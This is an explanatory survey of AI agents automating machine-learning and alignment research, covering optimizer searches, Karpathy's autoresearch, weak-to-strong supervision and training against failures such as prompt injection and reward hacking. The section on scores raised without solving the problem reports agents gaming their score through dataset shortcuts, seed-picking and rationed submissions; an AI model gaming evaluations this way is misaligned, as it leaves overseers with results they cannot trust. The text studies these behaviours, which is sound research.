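FunSearch counts bins exactly, so these failures did not come from a noisy or mistaken score. But the count measures a rule only on the instances it has packed, whereas matching 4,096 coefficients proves that a matrix multiplication scheme is correct for all matrices.

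For some packing rules, one can prove a guarantee that covers all instances. Best-fit, for example, never uses more than 1.7 times the minimum number of bins. But this guarantee is too loose to explain why best-fit usually wastes only a few percent, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that rules with strong worst-case guarantees often perform poorly in practice.

A tighter guarantee requires assumptions about the items. The learning-theory bounds described earlier, for example, would cover only new instances from the same distribution. A warehouse using an evolved rule would therefore need to keep comparing it with best-fit on recent items, which takes little compute because a program can run both rules on the same records.

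## Language-model agents that improve small training runs

A research agent is a language model that can run code, read the output and decide what to do next. When a run fails, the agent can study the error message or the loss curve, guess the cause and try a fix. The evolutionary search behind Lion instead changed programs at random, and its only feedback was each program's score. An agent can also look up published ideas and edit almost any part of a training program, whereas the language model in FunSearch only rewrote short functions.

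Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared this freedom with ordinary tuning in *Auto-Research Arena*. They gave six agent systems a small language-model training program and nine separate goals, such as reaching a set quality with the fewest parameters or in the shortest time. A standard tuning algorithm, limited to a fixed list of settings, was also allowed 100 experiments per goal and finished last. The algorithm cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while the agents, using Claude Opus 5, cut it to between 13.2 and 17.8 million. The algorithm reduced training time from 600 seconds to 510, and the agents reduced it to between 210 and 270. Goals like these favour design changes, so tuning might have done better if the only goal had been a lower loss.

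### OPTScientist's restricted language

Agents that can write any code often produce optimizers that crash or that nobody can interpret. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, therefore had agents write optimizers in a small special-purpose language. A program in this language declares its constants, what it remembers between steps, and the final update. A simplified Muon needs only two main lines:

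m = 0.95 m + 0.05 g

update = polar(m)

The polar operation evens out a matrix's scale across its directions. Before training, a compiler rejects programs with basic mistakes, such as applying a matrix operation to a vector or returning an update of the wrong shape.

Four agents share a record of past results. The Theorist proposes a hypothesis, based partly on recent failures, and the Designer turns it into several programs. The Engineer compiles the programs, tries to repair any that fail, and trains models with the rest. The Reviewer scores the results and decides whether the language is limiting the search. If so, the system can add an operation built from existing ones, such as a smooth blend of two updates.

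Candidates move through models of 49.8 million, 96 million, 201 million and 514 million parameters. The Reviewer's score gives extra weight to reaching the largest stage and doing well there, and subtracts points for instability and memory use. This staging resembles the one used for Lion, but here results at larger sizes also affect which ideas the agents try next.

### The rule it found

The search's main result is an optimizer called RS-MR. Like Muon, it keeps a running average m of the gradients, but it rescales the rows of m before evening out the directions:

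u = polar(row_norm(m))

It then divides u by a damping factor slightly above 1 and multiplies each block of the matrix by two gates, s and a, which lie between 0 and 1:

update = s · a · u / damping

The slow gate s tracks how well the block's gradients have agreed with their running average. The fast gate a measures how well the proposed update agrees with the current gradient. If there is no agreement on either measure, both gates settle at 0.5 and the block gets a quarter of the full step. RS-MR updates only the weight matrices inside the Transformer, and AdamW updates everything else, including the embeddings and output layer.

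Li and colleagues tested RS-MR on a 21-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained for 3,000 steps on about 3.15 billion tokens. They measured validation loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Optimizer | Final validation loss | Optimizer memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.7984 | 1,913 |
| Tenth-best discovered optimizer | 0.8015 | 1,913 |
| Muon | 0.8029 | 1,906 |
| AdamW | 0.8984 | 3,812 |
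| Lion | 0.9201 | 1,906 |

RS-MR had a lower loss than Muon at every checkpoint, and its final loss was 0.57% lower. This difference is equivalent to saving roughly 10% of the compute, according to Qiu and colleagues' estimate of how loss relates to compute.

The large gap between Muon and AdamW casts doubt on the baselines. By the same estimate, Muon would be nearly seven times as efficient as AdamW, while other comparisons put the figure between 1.1 and 2. So AdamW's settings were probably poor, and Muon's may not have been the best either. The search could adjust RS-MR's constants, but Li and colleagues describe no similar tuning of the baselines. RS-MR's gates also reduce the size of every update, so some of its lead could come from a better effective learning rate. Retuning Muon's learning rate would test this.

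### The proxy winner and the final winner

Li and colleagues chose RS-MR for its results on the long runs, although it was not the best candidate on the short proxy runs. They warn that proxy winners can be brittle, use too much memory or suit only short runs. They do not publish the proxy ranking, so it is unclear how much the order changed. The winning program's file name begins with "rank_008", which may mean that it placed eighth in an earlier ranking.

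The final order of the top five means little, because they finished within 0.00007 bits per byte of one another and Li and colleagues report no repeat runs with other seeds. All ten discovered optimizers beat Muon, which is better evidence than the winner's exact score. But Li and colleagues used the 21-layer runs to help choose the winner, so those runs are not a held-out test of it.

It is also unclear how much the four agents contributed. Li and colleagues label the ten optimizers "OpenEvolve-discovered", after an open-source system in which language models evolve code. They do not compare the full method with evolution alone.

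### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy used a much simpler system, autoresearch, in which one agent edits a short training program, runs it for a fixed time, and keeps the change if the validation loss falls. *"The Karpathy Loop"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

The agent worked on a model with 12 layers. Many of its changes corrected oversights in Karpathy's code. For example, AdamW's averaging constants were badly set, and one group of embeddings had no regularization. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* also lists attention windows that were too narrow and a missing scaling factor in the attention layers.

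Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. The project's *Leaderboard* records how long eight GPUs need to train a model that matches the original GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. The time fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Most of this reduction came from training on about 8% less text per parameter, and the model still reached a slightly lower validation loss.

The saving is unlikely to be luck. Seven identical runs of the old program had test scores between 0.251 and 0.268, while five runs of the new program averaged 0.269, better than the best of the seven.

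Karpathy reported that the 20 changes carried over to the deeper model, but the 11% figure is for all of them together. A few could have been useless or slightly harmful at 24 layers without anyone noticing. Removing them one at a time from the larger model would show which ones mattered.

At least one earlier setting in the same project had failed to carry over to a larger model. Karpathy had tuned the batch size on a 12-layer model and settled on half a million tokens, but a 26-layer model did better with a million, so he replaced the fixed number with a formula that depends on depth. *Leaderboard* now asks contributors for changes that work across a range of depths, which rules out some gains specific to one model.

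In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related speed contest, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. Some of the agent's changes in this round added new connections to the network, so it was no longer just correcting settings.

### Longer runs, larger models and other machines

In Arena, each search run trained a model for ten minutes. Chen and colleagues gave the resulting ideas to a new search, which combined and adapted them, then trained the final program for an hour. It reached 0.9112 bits per byte on held-out text, compared with 0.9295 for the original program at almost the same model size. The ideas remained useful in a run six times as long, but the original program had not been tuned for hour-long runs, and the researchers did not test larger models.

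*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes seven rules for selecting fine-tuning data that were found with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and retested with a 7-billion-parameter one. The rank correlation between the two model sizes was above 0.8, but the top two rules swapped places and the third fell to fifth. The smaller model was good enough to discard weak rules but not to pick the best one, as range restriction would predict.

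Which changes help can also depend on the GPU. The New Guard, a website, ran autoresearch on a laptop GPU with a third of the memory that Karpathy's setup assumes. In 127 experiments, the only changes that helped were those that made the model faster. Under a fixed time limit, a slow GPU completes few training steps, so a change that improves each step but makes it take longer will usually make the result worse, though the same change might help on a faster GPU.

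Results from private data are harder to judge. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after 37 overnight experiments on company data, but a single figure from one search does not show how well the changes would work elsewhere.

### Scores on datasets the agent has not seen

DiscoGen, the task generator by Goldie and colleagues, covers 14 areas of machine learning. It divides each training program into parts, such as the loss function, the network and the optimizer, and the agent rewrites the chosen parts. DiscoGen then tests each algorithm on datasets hidden from the agent. It creates the files for these datasets only after the agent has finished, which reduces the risk of a leak.

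DiscoBench is a fixed set of these tasks. For each area, it has one task for each part and another in which the agent must write all the parts. The agents started with files that specified only the inputs and outputs.

Goldie and colleagues compared solutions with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the baseline is rated d points above an agent, it should win a share of comparisons equal to

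1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the ratings. The first two show how often the agents produced code that worked at all:

| Agent's model | Working code, one part | Working code, all parts | Baseline's expected wins, discovery datasets | Baseline's expected wins, hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 64% | 70% |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 74% | 78% |
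| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 80% | 77% |

The agents lost to the hand-designed baseline more often than they won, even on the datasets they could use. Two of them did slightly worse on the hidden datasets and one did slightly better.

Success fell quickly as agents had to write more parts. Goldie, Wang and colleagues, in *DiscoGen*, the project's web page, give figures for a set of reinforcement-learning tasks:

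| Agent's model | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0% | 47.2% | 8.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.0% | 11.1% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 29.2% | 27.8% | 0% | 0% |

If DeepSeek-V3.2 had an independent 75% chance of getting each part right, it would succeed 42% of the time with three parts and 32% with four. The actual rates were much lower, probably because the parts also have to work together. All three models are from 2025, and newer agents would probably fail less often.

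Starting from working code instead of empty files raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 75.4% to 92.4% on a subset of the tasks, but the resulting algorithms were often close to the originals. An agent that edits a complete program, as in autoresearch, may therefore be more reliable but less likely to find something new.

Another experiment shows why the hidden score matters. Goldie and colleagues had another language model revise the agent's instructions 30 times, using either one task throughout or several different tasks. The agent's rating on hidden datasets was 965 with one task and 1,067 with 30. In areas of machine learning left out of this process, the rating rose less, from 983 to 1,024. The instructions developed on five tasks scored highest on the discovery datasets, so anyone who looked only at those datasets would have chosen the wrong ones.

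### General methods or tuning

Some critics said that autoresearch had merely rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating the choice of models and settings. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that an agent can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The Arena results support the view that agents search more effectively than a tuning algorithm, but they do not establish whether the agents find general methods.

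Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) suggests that much of the improvement by agents comes from tuning and recombining existing methods. It describes about 10,000 runs by two agents, Codex and Claude Code, which took roughly 14,000 GPU-hours. The agents tried to train a 124-million-parameter model to a target loss in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimizer, the initial weights and related settings. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. Both agents relied heavily on published variants of the Muon optimizer. When they had to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

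That failure may be partly due to how the agents tested ideas. They did not always retune the learning rate for a new optimizer, and Codex often stopped runs before the learning rate had decayed, which makes the scores from those runs unreliable. The agents also kept adding components and rarely removed any. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove unnecessary components and retune some settings, the changes saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude Code's final lead over the human record.

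Some of the gains also depended on the contest's rules. The winning learning-rate schedule was designed for 3,050 steps, although the model reached the target well before then. A schedule longer than the run helps when the run ends at a fixed loss, but a team that wants the best possible model would let the schedule finish. The contest also counts steps rather than time, so an optimizer can do well even if each step is slow.

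RS-MR combines known ideas too. MuonEq, one of the public Muon variants that Prime Intellect's agents used, also rescales the rows before evening out the directions, and Li and colleagues say they borrowed the gates from an existing method, MAGMA. A new combination can still be useful, and RS-MR is short enough for others to test elsewhere. In Arena, some agents reduced model size by reusing the same layers several times, which researchers were already studying. Such a design is more likely to work in other programs than a corrected constant.

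Few studies have directly tested whether the changes that agents find on small training runs also help on real targets. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) notes that work on research agents mostly measures progress within a single problem. A stronger test would try each change separately in another codebase, on another dataset and at another model size, against a baseline retuned for that setting. Narang and colleagues did something similar for changes to the Transformer.

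Tuning to one setup can still be worth the compute if a team often trains similar models. Karpathy's changes saved 11% on the model the project wanted to train, whether or not they would help anyone else. But a team that relies on such gains may have to repeat the search whenever its model, data or hardware changes.

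## Automated research on weak-to-strong supervision

Karpathy's agent tuned a small model, and the project could then train the larger model and time it. Research agents have also worked on the alignment problem of how people could train an AI system more capable than they are. Such a system, the real target, does not exist yet, so experiments use a proxy in which a small language model supervises a larger one.

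### A weak model in place of a human supervisor

Companies align most language models partly by training them to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from human judgements, so this works when people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model wrote a million lines of complicated code, people could not reliably judge whether it was safe to run.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study this problem with existing models. It has three steps:

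1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for some task. Then have it label new examples, which it does with many mistakes.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best the student could be expected to reach.

The teacher stands in for people, and the student for the more capable system they will have to supervise. Researchers have the correct labels, so they can measure how well the student did.

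A student model can do better than the teacher that trained it. Suppose the teacher labels 60% of examples correctly and makes its mistakes at random. The correct label is then the more common one for every kind of example, so a student that learned to give the most likely label could be right every time. Real teachers make systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers, and a student can learn to copy those. But a large student model has already learned a lot from its original training text. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels then only need to draw out an ability the student already has, which researchers call elicitation.

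Burns and colleagues give two reasons this proxy may be too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may easily imitate human mistakes, while today's students have had little training in imitating small models. Second, today's students were trained on text that includes many human examples of the tasks, but superhuman abilities may never appear in any training text, which could make them harder to elicit.

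### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

For example, suppose the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%. A student with 64.6% accuracy has closed 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.23. A student with 79.4% accuracy has closed 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

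PGR is noisier when the gap is smaller. One percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 when the gap is 5 points. Measuring the ceiling and the student's score requires correct labels, so nobody could calculate PGR for a task that people can't judge.

In the original experiments, the results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, plain training on the teacher's labels gave a median PGR of about 0.25. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 0.8 by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess puzzles but not on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. On that preference task, plain training recovered only about a tenth of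 the gap. None of the methods worked in all settings, so people had trouble with transfer on this problem before agents worked on it.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic (not the group that benchmarked optimizers) gave the problem to language-model agents called automated alignment researchers (AARs). The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Each training run took less than two hours.

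The agents worked on the chat task of predicting which of two answers to a request is better. Some of the test data came from the same two collections as the training data. The rest, which formed the out-of-distribution split, came from two other collections.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. Computing and model fees came to about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

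Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared findings and code. They never received the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human result, which would put it a little under 0.7. In preliminary trials, a fixed workflow also made the agents less effective. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to test an idea's main assumption in a small experiment before starting a full training run.

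The people and the agents earned their scores under unequal conditions. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would also have put in only 112 hours. More time and the freedom to invent methods might have helped the people narrow the gap, though at a much higher cost per hour.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods that the agents found:

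| Method | PGR | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Find a signal inside the student that separates better from worse answers, then adjust the student to be confident and consistent when the two answers swap places |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimate where the teacher is likely to be wrong and correct its labels |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Train only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representations |
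| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Train first on the half of the examples that the teacher labels most confidently, then on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Soften the labels of examples from which the student learns little |

The MDL curriculum is similar to the human baseline that trained only on the teacher's confident labels, one of four human baselines. It mainly adds a second phase of training on all the data at half the learning rate, but its PGR is at least 0.45 higher. Such a large gain from a small change suggests that the human baselines had room for improvement, although some of the difference could come from picking the best of many scores.

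The researchers also checked whether the agents had just added tricks until a method fitted this one dataset. Early in the search, the methods grew more complex as PGR rose. Later, their complexity stayed almost level while PGR kept rising, partly because the agents often tested which components mattered and removed the rest.

### How one method corrects the teacher

EM posterior is the method that Wen and colleagues later tried in production. It treats each teacher label as evidence about the correct answer and weighs it against the student's own opinion. For a pair of answers, A and B, it works as follows:

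1. Ask the student, before any training on the task, which answer is better. Repeat the question with several wordings and with the answers in both orders. Each time, record the margin, which is the log-probability of "A" minus that of "B".
2. Turn these margins into a prior, an initial probability that A is better.
3. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on this kind of example. The estimate depends on the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary between wordings, and whether the student and teacher agree. The method fits it by finding the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels, so it needs no correct labels.
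4. Combine the prior with the teacher's label using Bayes' rule. The result is a corrected label, such as "A is better with probability 0.3". Sharpen the label if the evidence is clear and soften it if not.
5. Train the student on the corrected labels. Then use its new predictions to estimate the teacher's reliability again and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

The name comes from expectation–maximization (EM), a statistical procedure that alternates between guessing hidden values, here the correct labels, and refitting a model to those guesses.

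Suppose the teacher prefers A, but the untrained student gives B a probability of 80%. Suppose also that, on examples like this one, the teacher chooses A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. The corrected probability of A is

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.30

The method therefore rejects the teacher's choice and trains the student to lean toward B. With this teacher, it does so only when the untrained student gives B a probability above about 64%. If the student gives B 55%, the corrected probability of A is 59%, so the method keeps the teacher's choice. The method can correct the teacher only where the untrained student already favors the other answer fairly strongly, and the correction helps only if that answer tends to be right.

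### From chat to mathematics and code

The test that gave the score of 0.97 already included some unfamiliar chat data. For a harder test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, where the student judged whether solutions to math or programming problems were correct. They could retune hyperparameters but not add or remove any part of a method.

Anthropic reports that the best method kept a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but fell to 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. The team might have foreseen this problem by measuring the untrained student's accuracy on a small labelled sample of code problems before running the full method.

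These results are good evidence that the best method was not specific to one chat dataset, because the agents had developed it without using mathematics or coding data. However, the test used the same teacher and student models, so it did not show whether the method works with others. Retuning also requires a way to measure success, and a team supervising a system whose work it could not check would have no correct labels to measure against. It might have to use the old settings and accept a lower score.

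### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The production test differed much more from the proxy, and its gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Wen and colleagues applied EM posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a different dataset of preferences between chat answers. Anthropic's shorter account says the team tested the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies the tested method as EM posterior, whose PGR was 0.78. The method that reached a PGR of 0.97 has no reported production test.

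Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step of the method, where the margins on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, this would be like the model giving B 55% instead of 80%. This happened too often, so the teacher's choices stood and the student trained on much the same labels as it would have without the method.

The researchers suspect that the fault lay in their setup, which asked the model to answer with a single token, "A" or "B". Letting the model reason before choosing, or comparing the probabilities it gave to the two full answers, might have produced stronger margins, so the trial does not rule out EM posterior for large models. Their diagnosis is hard to confirm because the model, the data and the training system all changed together. Running the method with a larger student on the original chat data would help separate the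 effects of scale from those of the new dataset.

Even so, the failure on Sonnet 4 resembles the second method's failure on code. In both cases the method relied on an ability the student had before training, and that ability was weaker in the new setting. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to rely on structure specific to the data and models used to find them.

Using a small proxy can also cause a search to miss good ideas. Approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the student's prompt, mostly failed in these experiments because the models were too limited, but they might work on more capable ones. A search that starts with small models would discard them, and staged screening carries the same risk.

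### Scores raised without solving the problem

Some agents raised their scores without finding a better way to learn from a weak teacher. They predicted the correct labels from accidental patterns in the datasets, got answers without using the teacher or the student, or tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. None of the researchers had foreseen this behaviour, and when they changed the environment to prevent it, the agents found other shortcuts. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries, so the reported results should not depend on them unless the team missed some.

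The researchers had tried to remove shortcuts in advance. In the programming data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level so a model could not guess the label from difficulty alone. But the math and programming data still contained so many other shortcuts that the researchers used only the chat task for the search.

Some shortcuts passed the out-of-distribution split, which is the usual defence against them. In the programming task, the training data contained easy and medium problems, while the split contained harder ones from the same collection. The added difficulty may make no difference to a student that relies on a pattern left by the way the dataset was built, rather than on checking the code. For example, if correct solutions were shorter than incorrect ones at every level of difficulty, a student that looked only at length would do as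 well on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

This is why Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. A dataset that comes from another source and was built differently is less likely to contain the same accidental pattern, while a real improvement in learning from weak labels should still help. Even a new dataset can share a flaw with the old one, for example if both contain solutions written by the same language models. Wen and colleagues also recommend using more than one dataset during the search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner later found, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that agents working on a single benchmark did not produce a result that generalized.

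### A test set used for choosing

The unlimited scoring would have been a problem even if no agent had used a shortcut. The agents used their test scores to choose their next steps, which turned the test set into a validation set (data used to choose between methods), so the winner's curse applies to the 0.97.

To estimate roughly how much luck could matter, suppose the test set had 1,000 examples, the true accuracy was 80%, and the gap between teacher and ceiling was 20 points. Random error in the measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, or 0.06 in PGR. Picking the best of 100 equally good methods with independent errors would add about 0.16 to the score. That is too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily determine which of the leading methods came first. The true effect could be smaller, because many of the methods were probably alike,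 or larger, because the agents could build each new method on the luckiest earlier one.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions stopped the agents from gaming the score only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept gaming the score.

Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but they held out their largest student, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks for a final test. The closest equivalent to that held-out test for the agents' best method is mathematics and code, where it scored 0.94 and 0.47. Those scores are a better guide than 0.97 to how it would do on another new task with the same two models.

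Anthropic notes that weak-to-strong supervision is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. It hopes that better methods could eventually train agents to judge research that has no such score, such as the quality of a project plan. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places the current experiments at an early stage of automation, in which people still judge how far the results generalize. People could judge this in the tests on mathematics, code and Sonnet 4 because they had labels or a held-out score to check against. A method trained to judge research plans could fail in the same way as EM posterior did on Sonnet 4, but without reliable labels the failure would be much harder to notice.

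## Automated research on ten measurable alignment failures

Some alignment failures are easier to measure than how well people would supervise a more capable model. Public benchmarks already test, for example, whether a model lies under pressure or gives in to a user who is wrong. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to train away failures such as sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (not the groups behind Lion and *Auto-Research Arena*) had agents search for training methods against ten failures, then tested how well the methods carried over.

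### How the agents searched

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one failure at a time, in teams of five. Before each search, four other agents surveyed the published methods. The team then repeated these steps for up to 48 hours, or until its scores stopped improving:

1. An agent reads the survey and the team's earlier results, then picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper that explains the method. The system freezes the text before training, so the agent cannot change its reasoning to suit the result.
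3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies answers from the agent or a larger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and shares the result with the team.

The ban on copying meant an agent could not train the small model to imitate Claude. About three-quarters of the methods used the target model's own answers as training data.

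The best method against deception recorded Gemma-2-2B's answers to neutral questions, then trained the model to give the same answers when the questions included pressure. Before this training, the model might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but say Sydney when a user offered a tip for a pleasing answer. The method also used pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model had to correct the false statements and accept the true ones, so contradicting everything would not work. Other examples taught it to keep following harmless instructions about formatting.

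A method like this can build new examples from the answers of whatever model it trains, which may help it carry over to larger models.

### The score and the capability check

The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

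The baseline is the target model's score before the agent trained it, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.95 has closed 0.9 of the gap. PGR has the same form, with a different baseline and ceiling.

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares (the nth root of their product for n benchmarks), so an agent gains most by working on its weakest benchmark. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is 0.43, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.63. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 would lift the score to 0.55, while raising one of the 0.9s to 1 would lift it only to 0.45. If even one benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero.

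A model can also look safer because it has become less capable. The evaluator therefore tested general knowledge (300 questions), school mathematics (200) and the ability to follow precise instructions (200). It rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the original model's interval.

This check missed fairly large losses. Instruction following got worse with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points for five of them. The winning method against reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but cannot show that capability is unchanged.

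Testing the difference in accuracy directly would have detected more losses than checking whether the confidence intervals overlap. With 200 questions and an accuracy of around 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so two intervals separate only after a drop of nearly 13 points. A direct test would detect a drop of about 9 points, so the five larger losses in instruction-following would probably be statistically significant.

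### Results for the ten failures

The table gives the winning method's overall score for each failure. The last column compares the size of the larger model used in a later test with that of the original target.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false when pressured | 82% | 4.5× |
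| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
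| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

These percentages do not show which failure is easiest to fix in general, because the benchmarks and target models differed. The targets had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and for each failure the researchers chose the model with the most room to improve. Such methods may improve models less when they already behave better.

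In a follow-up on sycophancy, the training objective mattered more than the data. When agents could only train the model to reproduce example answers, they closed at most 6% of the gap, even if they could create any examples they wanted. Letting them also train the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to each possible next word raised this to 18.7%. Each version had only one run, but the differences are large.

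### Hidden benchmarks and larger models

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents, in files that the agents' user account could not read. This benchmark had to test the same kind of failure in a different setting. For example, the hidden deception benchmark covered only lying under pressure, because a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies on a user's instructions.

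Some hidden benchmarks differed much more than others from the material used in the search. The prompt-injection agents trained models to resist attacks in ordinary text, while the hidden benchmark, InjecAgent, tested a model that used software tools. By contrast, the hidden benchmark for power seeking used new games from a collection already used in the search. For privacy, it was a section on European data-protection law from a benchmark whose other sections the agents had used.

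The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. This is good evidence that the methods did more than fit the benchmarks used in the search. But the original model had received no extra safety training, so the result doesn't show whether the agents' methods would beat a well-tuned published method on the hidden benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues then applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. For four failures, the larger model also came from a different family, such as Phi instead of Llama, so the methods did not depend on one developer's models. However, the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and these increases in size were small compared with Celo2's, which was a factor of a million.

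This test was also slightly less independent than the one on the original targets. For each failure, the researchers chose whichever leading method did best on the hidden benchmark. They then tested the larger models on the same benchmark, so the chosen methods may suit it unusually well.

### Audits with Petri

Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models in simulated conversations instead of with fixed questions. As Anthropic describes it, a researcher writes a short instruction about the behaviour to investigate. An auditor model then simulates the users and tools the target model interacts with, and can go back and try a different approach. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript.

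The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops Petri. Anthropic transferred it so that people would see its results as independent of any AI company. The documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists over 170 built-in instructions, but Chen and colleagues wrote their own for each failure.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit the models. It invented new scenarios, talked to the target for one, three or five turns, and rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The trained models scored lower than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length, and the larger models showed the same pattern. These audits are the study's cleanest held-out test because the researchers did not use them to choose any method.

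A model that recognizes an audit may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that more realistic scenarios led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models showed signs of recognizing a test. It counted only cases in which a model mentioned the test in its reasoning, so it doesn't show how often models notice without saying so. Recognition is probably a minor problem for the small models in the main experiments, since even two untrained models with 32 and 72 billion parameters showed almost no sign of it.

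### Searching on a single benchmark

To check whether using several benchmarks helped, Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with only one, Open Prompt Injection. They then tested its best method on the others:

| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection, used in the search | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | 2.0% |
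| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The researchers conclude that the method learned one benchmark's surface features, and the two Tensor Trust results support this conclusion. But their discussion leaves out the InjecAgent result, which was almost as good as the result on the benchmark used in the search. Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both hide instructions in material the model has to process, whereas the Tensor Trust attacks come from an online game in which players try to defeat each other's defences, so the method may have fixed one form of prompt injection but not another.

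InjecAgent was also the hidden benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. This narrow method would have passed that test easily, even though it did worse than the original model against extraction attacks. A good result on one hidden benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of a general fix than it may seem.

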